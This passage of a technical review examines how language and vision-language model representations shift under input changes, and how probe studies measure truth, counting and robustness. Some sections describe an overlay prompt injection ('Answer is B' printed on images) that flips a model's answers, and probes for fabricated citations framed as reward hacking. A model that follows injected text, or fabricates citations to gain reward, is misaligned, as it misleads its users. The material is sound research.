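The guarantee depends on the assumption that, in the embedding space, an image's cosine similarity to a caption measures how strongly the image has the property the caption describes. The calculation never passes a picture of a triangular gyoza through the encoder. If the encoder places such pictures away from the path, the guarantee does not apply to them. Yang and colleagues partly allow for this with a tolerance δ. If the true vector lies within δ of the path, the answer is still safe wherever the predicted class leads each other class by more than δ times the distance between their caption vectors. In the example, where the caption vectors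 are 0.8 apart, the starting point is safe for any δ below 0.5. The user has to choose δ because Yang and colleagues did not estimate the size of the error for real images.

One test compared the caption-based paths with sequences of images that show a gradual change. For generated pictures of pets changing colour, the share of the range over which the answer stayed the same differed by an average of 6.9 percentage points between the caption-based path and a path fitted to the images. An older method, which draws a straight line between two images, differed from the fitted path by 12.6 points. For real photographs of aircraft from different viewpoints, the caption-based path was off by 26.8 points, so the assumption that it matches the change in the images can fail badly. CLIP also put the real photographs in order, which makes that comparison less independent.

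Even where the assumption holds, the certificate covers only the invariance of the prediction. The vector still moves along the path, and the calculation shows how far it can go before the answer changes. If r is 0.8 in the example above, the vector has moved by 0.66, about two-thirds of its length, when it reaches 48.4 degrees. The method resembles the earlier safe-distance bound for a linear head, except that it follows one particular path. A certificate for the encoder would have to bound the distance between h(x) and h(T(x)) for every permitted change to the image.

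### Splitting the vector instead of changing the input

Some researchers use "stability" for a property that involves no change to the input. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) introduces a measure called Shesha, which tests whether different parts of a vector encode the same relationships among a set of inputs. Shesha randomly divides the vector's coordinates into two halves and computes the cosine distance between every pair of inputs using each half alone. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, averaged over 30 random divisions. It is near 1 if both halves put the pairs in the same order from closest to furthest, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

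An encoder can have a high Shesha score or be invariant to paraphrasing without having both properties. Suppose an encoder records the number of words in a message and their average length, and repeats both numbers hundreds of times. Almost any half of its coordinates gives the same distances, so its Shesha score is close to 1, but a paraphrase can move the whole vector. Another encoder might be perfectly invariant to paraphrasing and store the product in one half of its coordinates and the type of complaint in the other. Many random halves would mix the two differently, and the score could be much lower.

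Shesha also depends on the coordinate axes, whereas distances over the whole vector do not. Raju rotated one representation so that its axes followed the directions of greatest variation. The rotation preserved every distance between inputs, and would preserve the movement caused by any T, but the Shesha score fell from 0.903 to nearly zero.

DINOv2's representations transfer well to new tasks, but its Shesha scores were in the bottom quarter of 170 image models on five of six datasets. Raju did not alter any images to compute the scores, so they don't show that altering an image moves DINOv2's representations unusually far. The low scores do matter to anyone who measures movement on selected coordinates to save computing time, since another selection might give a different result. Raju also trained linear probes on random subsets of coordinates. Among models whose representations suited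 the task equally well, those with higher Shesha scores had probe results that varied less between subsets, again on five of the six datasets.

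## Testing with probes: trained once or trained again

Researchers often care less about how far a whole vector moves than about a single property, such as whether representations of true and false statements can still be told apart. They can test this with probes in two ways after applying a transformation T to the statements. A fixed probe is trained on the original statements and applied unchanged to the transformed ones. A retrained probe is trained on some of the transformed statements and tested on others. The same encoder can pass one test and fail the other.

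### Five ways the vectors can end up

Suppose an encoder represents every true statement as (1, 0) and every false one as (−1, 0). A linear probe trained on these vectors learns the weights (1, 0), so its score is the first coordinate. Its AUC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one (with ties counting as half), is 1.

| Movement under T | True statements | False statements | AUC, fixed probe | AUC, retrained probe |
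|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shared shift | (1, 5) | (−1, 5) | 1 | 1 |
| Collapse | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exchange | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

After the rotation, the fixed probe gives every statement a score of 0, so it does no better than chance. But the two classes are as far apart as before, and a new probe with weights (0, 1) separates them perfectly. The fixed probe's failure therefore does not show that the encoder has lost the information.

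Both probes work perfectly after the shared shift, although the representation is far from invariant. Every vector has moved by 5, two and a half times the distance between the classes, and its cosine similarity to the original is only 0.20. If a retrained probe succeeds, the classes are separable, but the fixed probe can still fail, as it does after the rotation and the exchange.

A decline in the retrained probe's performance is evidence against invariance. If h(T(x)) = h(x) for every statement, the original and transformed training sets contain the same vectors, so the two probes can differ only because of randomness in training.

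The result also depends on the score used. If T added (5, 0) to every vector, true statements would move to (6, 0) and false ones to (4, 0). The fixed probe would still rank true statements above false ones, so its AUC would be 1. But its cut-off is at zero, so it would call every statement true, and its accuracy would be 50% if half of them were false.

In principle, a retrained probe can always match a fixed one, because training could arrive at the same weights, but it may do worse if its training examples are too few or too varied. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on 70% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and tested them on the rest. These probes generally had a lower AUC than probes trained on simple factual statements and transferred to MMLU. A weak retrained probe therefore does not prove that information was lost either, and both tests are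 worth running.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely get different final vectors in a language model, so a complete collapse should almost never happen. When a property is described as "lost", this usually means that a certain kind of probe, trained on a certain amount of data, can no longer recover it.

### Fixed probes that fail while new ones succeed

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on ordinary statements. On negated statements, however, their AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that they almost always scored a false statement as more likely to be true than a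 true one. An AUC of 0 requires as much information as an AUC of 1, because reversing every answer gives a perfect classifier. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both ordinary and negated statements.

Poulis and colleagues explain this with two directions. True and false statements swap sides along the first when a sentence contains "not", but true statements stay on the same side along the second. At layer 7, the first direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the second for about 10%. At layer 12 they accounted for about 33% each, and in deeper layers the second accounted for more than the first. Whether a fixed probe still works on negated statements therefore depends on the layer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found that probes recovered the truth of negated statements with accuracy at or near the ceiling in every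 model tested, although several models not yet trained as assistants did not use this information in their answers.

Negation changes a statement's meaning, but adding words that leave its truth unchanged can cause a similar failure. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions that separated true from false simple factual statements became almost perpendicular to those found without the question, a rotation like the one in the table. Probes trained without the question lost much of their AUC at some layers when tested with it.

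Fixed probes also fail when the task becomes harder. A probe trained on statements about the number of cities in lists of two had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists had 0.82. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports a similar gap. A probe trained on 4,026 general true and false statements had an AUC of 0.434 at detecting fabricated citations, but one trained on 2,294 citations worked on citations from other questions. The researchers had committed in advance to treating a poor first result as a failure of transfer, not as evidence that the model did not represent fabrication.

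The angle between probe directions largely explains these failures. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), most pairs of probes trained on different tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and transfer succeeded only between probes that pointed in similar directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) adjusts cosine similarity for how much the representations vary in each direction. This adjusted measure predicted how well a probe would transfer almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit).

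### Retrained probes on altered statements

Language models often do worse on a test when someone changes its wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked whether the models fail to use what they know or whether the knowledge itself is tied to particular wordings. They trained a new probe for every transformation, because a fixed probe can fail even when the model still represents the information.

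They trained over 2,000 probes on ten language models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. One dataset, True-False, consists of simple statements about cities, animals and other topics. For three question-and-answer datasets (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA), they joined each question to a correct or an incorrect answer. They altered the text in five ways:

- typos, with one to five character edits
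- stray punctuation, inserted every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters
- the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish
- negation.

Haller and colleagues used the vector of the last word piece as the representation. They applied a linear probe and a more powerful one with three hidden layers. They also used P(True), which measures the model's output and needs no probe. For this, they asked the model whether a statement was correct and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies.

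To put the transformations on one scale, they estimated how unfamiliar each version of the text was to the model by its perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier word pieces)),

where the text has N word pieces and uᵢ is the i-th. If a model gives each word piece a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. For OLMo, a model with public training data, text with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in that data, with a correlation of −0.69.

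Finally, they fitted a straight line to AUC against average perplexity. A slope of zero means that true and false statements stay equally separable as the text becomes less familiar, and a negative slope means that they become harder to separate. On True-False the slopes were:

| Model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
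| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −0.79 | −1.45 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −0.84 | −1.37 | −0.54 |
| OLMo-2 7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.70 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text swaps the two probe slopes for Llama 3.1 8B, but they differ by less than their standard errors. All three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for that model on the unaltered statements, so their scores could fall a long way.

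A flat slope does not always indicate stability. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUC started at only 0.59 and had little room to fall. For Gemma-3 4B, the linear probe's slope was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.00, on all four datasets. Random variation alone would normally produce some slope, so that probe may never have learned to separate the statements.

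The largest Llama model had the steepest decline with both probes, but with P(True) its decline was less steep than those of the 3B and 8B models. So its answers held up better than the smaller models' answers, while its last vector became harder to probe.

Haller and colleagues also checked whether the decline was confined to facts the model did not know. They selected the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in the ordinary test. The AUC was higher on these questions, but it fell at least as fast. The non-linear probe's slope was −0.67 on the correctly answered questions and −0.53 on the full set, and for P(True) the slopes were −0.67 and −0.59. So even when the model had answered the original question correctly, true and false statements became harder to tell apart as the text changed.

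### Two slopes for the same test

Elsewhere in the paper, the slope for the same model, probe and test is −1.76. According to the appendix, the steeper figure comes from 11 MMLU topics, chosen partly to save computing time, while the paper's later analyses by topic use all 57, which probably explains the difference.

The 11 topics include high-school European, US and world history, which have three of the four steepest slopes in the test, between −1.80 and −2.04. Their questions are unusually long, at more than 200 words on average. But the choice of topics probably does not explain the whole gap, because the simple average of the topic slopes is −1.06 for the 11 and −0.79 for all 57, a much smaller difference than the one between −1.76 and −0.53.

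P(True) has a similar gap, with slopes of −1.95 and −0.59. In both cases the steeper slope is 3.3 times the other. The matching ratio suggests that both gaps have the same cause, such as a difference in the spread of perplexity between the two sets of questions.

The scale of the slopes is unclear. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but in a regression with one predictor, standardising both variables within the same data makes the slope equal to the correlation coefficient, which must lie between −1 and 1. Several of their slopes fall outside that range, including −5.30 for the 70B model on MMLU, so they must have scaled the variables in some other way. The slopes can rank models on one dataset, but they do not show how much AUC a model lost.

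### Separability and damaged sentences

Haller and colleagues conclude that representations of truth "collapse" as text becomes less familiar. Because they retrained the probes, the declines in AUC are evidence against invariance, but a steady AUC does not show that the vectors stayed in place.

Negation is the clearest example. It did not affect the AUC of either probe, and Haller and colleagues describe the representations as robust to it. But negation reverses a statement's truth, so they also reversed the labels. If the representations of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" swapped places exactly, as in the exchange, the retrained probe would still have an AUC of 1. The result shows that a probe can recover the truth of negated statements, but it cannot show invariance under a meaning-preserving change, because negation changes the meaning.

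Some of the other transformations may damage the meaning by accident. One wrong letter turns "Tehran is in Iran" into "Tehran is in Iraq", which is false but would keep the label "true". Suppose this happens to a share ε of the statements in each class, and an ideal probe reads the actual truth of every sentence. A random pair of one "true" and one "false" statement has both labels right with probability (1 − ε)², and exactly one wrong with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which produces a tie. The AUC is therefore

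(1 − ε)² + ½ × 2ε(1 − ε) = 1 − ε.

With 10% of the labels wrong, even this ideal probe would score 0.90. Heavier noise probably damages more sentences, so some of the decline could come from the test itself. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their transformations are unnatural. They did not use ordinary paraphrases because these are hard to generate reliably.

Their choice of vector may also exaggerate the loss. They used only the vector for the last word piece, and they took it from the layer that worked best for the original statements, even when testing the altered ones. Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable at different depths for different tasks. With a typo, the model might not represent what a sentence claims until a later layer, and Yoda's word order changes which word comes last. In both cases the information could be available at another layer or position.

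Translation does not fit the familiarity explanation, because it barely changed perplexity but lowered the AUC more than the other transformations with similar perplexity did. Fluent French is familiar to these models, so something else must have made truth harder to detect, perhaps translation errors or weaker knowledge in French and Spanish. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) found smaller effects from translating only the query. Llama-3.1's probing score fell by 6.7 points for Italian and hardly changed for Spanish or Chinese, while Gemma-2's fell by an average of 12.5 points for Spanish and Italian.

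The study is good evidence that truth becomes harder to recover from one vector at one layer when the text is unusual, but weaker evidence that the model's knowledge has collapsed. A direct test of invariance would compare the vectors themselves. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) takes a step in this direction by measuring how stable the internal state is for each fact or problem. Its benchmark has 76,766 controlled queries about 4,411 facts and mathematical problems.

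### A direction that failed on paraphrases

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, used only a fixed probe to study models trained to give wrong answers. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five language models, one on correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and the other on plausible but incorrect answers. The training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additional ones, called an adapter.

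Linear probes distinguished the two versions' representations with an AUC above 0.999. But the direction learned from the original questions had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded questions. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends largely on how the questions are worded.

That is possible, but other results in the study make it less convincing. For four of the five models, a probe trained on TruthfulQA had an AUC above 0.99 on MMLU, whose questions differ in both wording and subject. It would be odd for a direction to work on entirely new questions but fail when a word is replaced with a synonym. Replacing words, restructuring the sentence, and translating it into another language and back also gave AUCs within 0.02 of one another for every model. If wording were the cause, light edits should lower the AUC less than heavy ones.

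The drop could also have come from a change of adapters. Zolfaghari had lost access to the original computing environment and notes that the training settings for the paraphrase test may not match those of the main experiment. The study does not report how well the direction performed with the paraphrase test's adapters on the original wording of the same held-out questions. Without that figure, we cannot tell how much of the drop came from the paraphrases.

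A retrained probe would help to separate the explanations. All three tests below should use the same adapters and questions that the probe has not seen:

| Fixed probe, original wording | Fixed probe, paraphrases | Retrained probe, paraphrases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | The direction changed, but the information is still there |
| High | Low | Low | Paraphrasing made the information harder to recover |
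| Low | Low | High or low | The fixed probe had already failed before the rewording |

To support the claim that only the direction changed, the retrained probe would have to score close to 0.999 on new questions. A high score on its training questions would not support the claim. Zolfaghari used 106 examples for each kind of paraphrase, and each vector from the Llama model has 4,096 entries. With that many entries, a linear probe can almost always separate 106 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. The versions of each question must also all be in either the training set or the test set, or the probe could succeed by recognising the question.

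Some fixed probes still work on reworded text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained a probe on representations from the language model Qwen2-7B to tell correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. The probe's AUC was 0.998 on the training answers and 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. The rewording was mild, adding only phrases such as "Simply put" or "To be precise" before otherwise unchanged answers. Because the questions were also new, rewording alone may have caused less than the full drop in AUC.

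### Changing the labels, or adding noise

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) also retrained probes in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, but they changed the definition of truth, not the input. Their statements include fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and sentences about invented places, drugs and words. They first labelled only real-world truths as "true". They then relabelled some of the fictional or invented statements as "true", trained a new probe, and counted how many real-world truths the original probe accepted but the new one rejected.

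Across 21 models, the typical share of such reversals was below 2% for statements about cities, 4% for medical statements and 8% for definitions of words. These small shares show that changing the labels hardly moved the boundary between true and not true for statements that are actually true. The experiment did not test rewording, because T leaves each statement unchanged and so h(T(x)) = h(x) by construction.

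Dies and colleagues also tested the models' own answers in the same way. They put 100 of the relabelled statements before each question and asked whether a true statement was correct. When the added statements were invented, the median share of reversals was 51% to 53% for cities and 49% to 67% for definitions. The probe experiment used the same representations throughout, but here the added statements changed the model's input and so could have changed its representations too. The contrast with the probes therefore does not show that the representations stayed stable while the answers changed.

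Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, altered the representations directly. The study used linear probes during the early training of a small language model, OLMo-2 1B, to distinguish morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The probes' average accuracy reached about 94% by training step 4,000 and barely changed through step 36,000.

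Reblitz-Richardson then added random noise to the vectors and recorded how much it took to bring the probe's accuracy below 60%. The less noise it takes, the more fragile the representation. If a vector lies at distance m from the probe's boundary and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, the vector stays on the correct side with probability

Φ(m/σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 3, a vector at distance 1 stays on the correct side 63% of the time and one at distance 3 does so 84% of the time. A probe classifies both correctly when there is no noise, so accuracy does not reveal the difference.

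The noise needed fell from 18.3 to 4.7 between steps 4,000 and 36,000, which suggested that the representation was becoming more fragile while accuracy stayed flat. But distances to the boundary also depend on the size of the vectors. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer to a standard size, the noise needed rose from 13.8 to 15.0, so most of the apparent drop came from a change in scale.

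A smaller difference remained after this correction. Reblitz-Richardson further trained copies of the model on fables and fairy tales, on a text by Darwin, or on repeated sentences such as "Stealing is wrong". Final probe accuracy was 74% to 75% in all three cases. The model trained on repeated sentences was the most fragile, tolerating noise of 1.37 after rescaling, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. The confidence interval for the difference between this model and the one trained on fables barely excluded zero.

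Fragility still does not measure invariance to rewording, because random noise pushes a vector in every direction, while a paraphrase moves it in a particular one. The shift from (1, 0) to (1, 5) doesn't change the probe's score, and neither would a longer shift in the same direction. Reblitz-Richardson left paraphrases to future work.

### How much the probe learns for itself

A retrained probe can also succeed by computing the answer instead of reading it from the representation. A language model's final vector almost surely identifies the prompt, so a probe of unlimited power could reconstruct the whole sentence and compute whether it was true. A linear probe limits this risk, but it can miss information that the encoder stores in a more complicated form.

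Haller and colleagues used both a linear probe and a more powerful non-linear one. If unusual text had merely moved information about truth into a form that a linear probe could not read, the non-linear probe's performance should have declined less. On True-False, it declined about as steeply as the linear probe's, or more steeply, for most models. The non-linear probe may have needed more data, but there is little sign that it recovered what the linear one had missed.

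Control tasks measure how much a probe can learn on its own. In the original version that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The encoder could not have learned these random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised each word's label. A probe with 97% accuracy on the real task and 95% on the control is less informative about the representation than one with 90% and 55%. Another approach measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using a probe, which penalises probes that need many examples or a complicated rule.

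In a different check, Zolfaghari shuffled the labels of whole examples and found AUCs between 0.495 and 0.500. This makes errors in the testing procedure less likely, but it doesn't rule out that the probe was detecting something other than honesty. When Zolfaghari trained two adapters on random data unrelated to honesty, a probe could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00, so any two adapters apparently leave different traces. The direction that separated these two was nearly perpendicular to the honesty direction, but removing it still made the honesty probe's predictions somewhat worse.

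A further control is to train a classifier on the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applied this control to earlier probes trained on both ordinary and negated statements about cities. Without retraining, the probes for two sizes of Llama-2 were 96% and 99% accurate on negated statements about Spanish–English translation, while the wording-only classifier was 50% accurate. Reblitz-Richardson similarly tested a moral probe on types of sentence it had not been trained on, in which almost all the words that indicated the answer were new. The probe averaged 85% accuracy, compared with 60% for a classifier based only on which words were present. In both studies, the fixed probe therefore used information that the words alone did not provide.

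## Cases where the answer and the representation come apart

Appending an unused entry to a representation proved that the representation can change while the answer stays the same. In several studies, researchers have looked for this in models that were not built to demonstrate it. In others, they have looked for the reverse, where a model answers wrongly even though its representation contains the information needed to answer correctly.

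### Altered pictures, unchanged answers

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which take a picture and a question as input and answer in words. The questions came from two multiple-choice tests, SEED-Bench and MMMU, and from POPE, which asks whether a particular object is in the picture.

Most of the results are for Qwen3-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on about 14,000 SEED-Bench pictures. Each picture had about 24 altered versions: eight shifted sideways by up to 16 pixels, eight with a border added or cropped, three rescaled, two rotated by 30 degrees, and up to three with short text printed on them. The researchers took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. This answer changed on 7.9% of the altered versions, and 37.6% of the pictures had at least one version that changed it.

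If every version had an independent 7.9% chance of changing the answer, 86% of the pictures (1 − 0.921²⁴) would have had at least one change. The changes are therefore concentrated in a minority of pictures, probably those where the model's top two options had similar probabilities from the start.

To see what happened inside the model, Wani and colleagues took vectors from the last layer at five points and compared them with the vectors for the original picture. These are the average cosine similarities for three of the alterations:

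| Where they took the vector | Sideways shift | Rotation | Text overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last position before the answer, no options given | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.866 |
| Last position before the answer, options given | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.918 |
| Average over the answer, no options given | 0.980 | 0.959 | 0.922 |
| Average over the answer, options given | 0.994 | 0.983 | 0.963 |
| Average over an answer in the model's own words, options given | 0.991 | 0.980 | 0.820 |

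At the last of these points they also measured a baseline distance using unrelated pictures. A sideways shift moved the vector by 4.1% of that distance, a rotation by 8.8% and a text overlay by 77.7%. They conclude that overlays can move a representation towards the region of unrelated pictures even though the answer stays the same.

### Averages that include changed answers

That conclusion is about pictures whose answer did not change, but the averages cover every altered picture, including the 19.2% of overlays that changed the answer. The changed answers probably do not account for all of the movement. At the last point in the table, overlays moved the vector by 0.177 on average, and the baseline distance was 0.228. If the vector moved as far as it would for an unrelated picture whenever the answer changed, those cases would contribute 0.192 × 0.228 = 0.044 to the average. The other 80.8%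 of cases would contribute the remaining 0.133, so they would have moved by 0.165 on average, or 72% of the baseline distance.

A more serious difficulty is that this vector is an average over the words the model writes, while Wani and colleagues used the probabilities of the listed options to judge whether the answer had changed. The model might still rank option B first but describe it in different words, which would move the vector. They acknowledge this and say that they base their conclusions about movement on the other points where the wording is not free, but the 77.7% figure comes from this vector. Its standard deviation is 88.6 percentage points, so some vectors hardly moved while others moved much further than the typical distance between unrelated pictures. A mixture of unchanged and rewritten answers would produce that pattern.

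The vectors taken before the answer avoid the problem because the model has not written anything yet. With no options given, their similarity under overlays was 0.866. If the vectors had moved only in the 19.2% of cases where the answer changed, the average similarity in those cases would have to be about 0.30, which seems implausibly low. So here too, the vectors probably moved in some cases where the answer stayed the same. It is harder to say whether the movement is large, because the published baseline for this model applies to the free answers.

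Better evidence comes from another measurement in the same study. The model divides a picture into a grid of patches and computes a vector for each. Dirichlet energy measures how much neighbouring patches differ:

E = Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring patches i and j. For this measure, Wani and colleagues reported the cases with changed answers separately. Overlays lowered the energy by 33.87 on average over all cases, and by 34.27 where the answer changed. The average for unchanged answers must therefore be about 33.8. The overlays disturbed the patch vectors just as much when the answer survived as when it did not. Energy does not measure how far a vector has moved, but it cannot change unless some of the vectors do.

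The movement close to the baseline distance did not recur in Gemma-3, another family of models. Overlays moved the free-answer vector by 18% of that distance in the 4-billion-parameter model and by 21% in the 12-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, rotation moved the vector slightly further than the overlay did.

### Text that names an answer

The overlays carried messages such as "Answer is B". A person would still recognise the picture underneath, but the message adds information that bears directly on the question, so the change does not preserve meaning. An encoder that ignored such text would also be unable to read road signs and menus. The resulting movement in the representation is therefore weak evidence of a failure of invariance.

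Wani and colleagues included two controls of the same size and shape, a box filled with random characters and an empty box. The answer changed on 19.2% of pictures with a message, 6.4% of those with random characters and 4.3% of those with an empty box. Covering part of the picture accounts for about 4 points, marks that look like text add another 2, and the message's meaning accounts for the remaining 13, two-thirds of the total. Wani and colleagues describe the message as prompt injection, an instruction planted in the model's input, in this case through the pixels.

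Each message named an option that the model had not chosen, so when the model's original answer was right, the message named a wrong one. The model then switched to a wrong answer 10.7% of the time. When the original answer was wrong, 22% of the messages led to the right one. Each question had four options, so only a third of those messages named the right answer. If all the corrections came from that third, the model followed them about two-thirds of the time. Wani and colleagues conclude that the model resists most overlays, but this seems to apply mainly to questions it could already answer.

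Of the three changes, adding an empty box comes closest to preserving meaning. In the smaller Gemma-3 model, it moved the free-answer vector by 9% of the baseline distance, compared with 15% for random characters and 18% for a message. So the vector moved about half as far when there was no message to read as when there was one.

Rotating a picture can also change the right answer to a question about which object is on the left. As a check, the researchers altered 100 pictures from another collection in ways that leave every object in place. Blurring changed 8.0% of the answers and heavier compression changed 7.4%, while changing brightness and contrast had almost no effect. However, blurring can remove a detail that the question depends on.

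### Larger models

Larger models were generally more accurate on SEED-Bench but not more stable:

| Model | Accuracy | Answers changed by a message | Pictures with at least one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 27.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.1% | 34.3% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
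| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 8.7% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 20.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 31.6% | 67.1% |

Wani and colleagues attribute the largest Qwen model's oddly low accuracy to their scoring method and do not rely on its results. The smallest LLaVA model changed its answers least often, but its accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that ignored the picture would never change its answer, so the smallest model may be stable partly because it makes little use of the picture.

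Wani and colleagues suggest that larger models draw sharper but more fragile boundaries between answers. The results are compatible with that, but a larger model may also be better at reading the overlaid text, which would explain some of the changed answers under text overlays. It would not explain why the larger version of Gemma-3 also changed its answer more often under shifts and rotations.

### Ten apples

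When Llama-3.2-1B has to count how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces, it answers 8. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, traced this error through five small language models:

| Model | Answer for ten apples | Layer at which the wrong number settles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 14 of 16 |
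| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 26 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 24 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | – |

Venkatesh first trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the number of repetitions from the vector at the last position. The 13 lists had 3 to 15 repetitions, and each was held out in turn for testing. In Llama-3.2-1B the predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.99) from the first layer onwards, including the layer where the wrong answer settles.

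The next step was to apply the model's output head to the vectors from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. It shows which number would score highest if the model stopped at a given layer. In each layer, a feed-forward block (MLP) follows attention and processes each position's vector separately. In Llama-3.2-3B, the highest-scoring number was 10 at the input to layer 26 and after attention, but 14 after the MLP.

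A probe could still recover the count after the MLP block had acted, with an R² of 0.95 at layer 26, so Venkatesh's conclusion that the MLP "overwrites" a correct count is too strong. The block adds something to the vector that affects the head's output more than the count does. In the smaller Llama model, the favoured number before the decisive block was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words, so the block replaced one wrong number with another.

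Removing the block tests whether it causes the error. When Venkatesh set its output to zero in Llama-3.2-1B, the model never gave the right count. It still answered 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11 words, answered 16 for lists of 12 and 15, and now answered 7 for a list of 8, which it had previously counted correctly. In the larger Llama model, Venkatesh instead replaced the block's output with its average output on lists of different words. This moved the scores towards the right answer at every length tested. The model now counted lists of 9 and 11 words correctly, but it answered 11 for a list of 10 and 13 for a list of 12. The block contributes to the error in both models, but removing it is not enough to repair either.

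The probe may also have read something simpler than a count. In its training lists, the number of apples rose in step with the length of the prompt, so any quantity that grows steadily with length would have predicted the number. This would explain why the number was readable after only one layer. Testing the probe on lists of the same length with different numbers of apples could show whether this happened. Some answers may also depend on something simpler than a count. Qwen2.5-3B counts ten apples correctly, but it also answers 10 when a banana replaces one of the apples in the middle of the list. It answers 0 for a list of ten bananas, so it is not simply reporting the length.

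The wording of the request changed the outcome in Llama-3.2-3B, although the list always contained ten apples:

| Wording | Favoured number before the layer-26 block | After the block | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The model gave three different answers to five versions of one question, so its predictions were not invariant to rewording. For the original and "how many" wordings, it favoured the same number before the block but different numbers after it, so the number favoured before the block does not determine the one favoured after. For "tally", the correct answer emerged only after the block. Venkatesh did not run the probes on the reworded requests, so it is unknown whether the count was equally readable in all five versions.

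Separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars made the same model answer correctly. With spaces, the layer-26 block raised the score for 14 relative to the score for 10 by 1.75. With the other separators, the block lowered this relative score by 2.13 to 4.13. None of these other separators helped Llama-3.2-1B.

### A space in the program

Separators have a similar effect in program code. Language models split code into pieces based on which character sequences were common in a large body of text, rather than into the units the programming language defines. An extra space can therefore change the pieces without changing the program. For example, a model may split ".factorial" into ".factor" and "ial", but ". factorial" into "." and " factorial".

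In *TOKDRIFT*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) applied 24 such rewrites to Java and Python programs. Six changed the style of names, such as sortedList to sorted_list, and eighteen added spaces. Nine models then fixed bugs, summarised programs or translated them from one language into the other. The researchers ran tests on the resulting programs and counted how often a rewrite turned a correct result into an incorrect one or the reverse. This happened for 9.26% of the inputs changed by a naming rewrite and 8.29% of those changed by a spacing rewrite.

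Average accuracy hardly reflected these changes, because gains and losses largely cancelled out. Across the nine models, no rewrite lowered it by more than 2.90 percentage points or raised it by more than 0.32. Even the 9.26% understates how often the output changed, because Li and colleagues counted a result as stable when a model wrote two different programs that both passed or both failed the tests.

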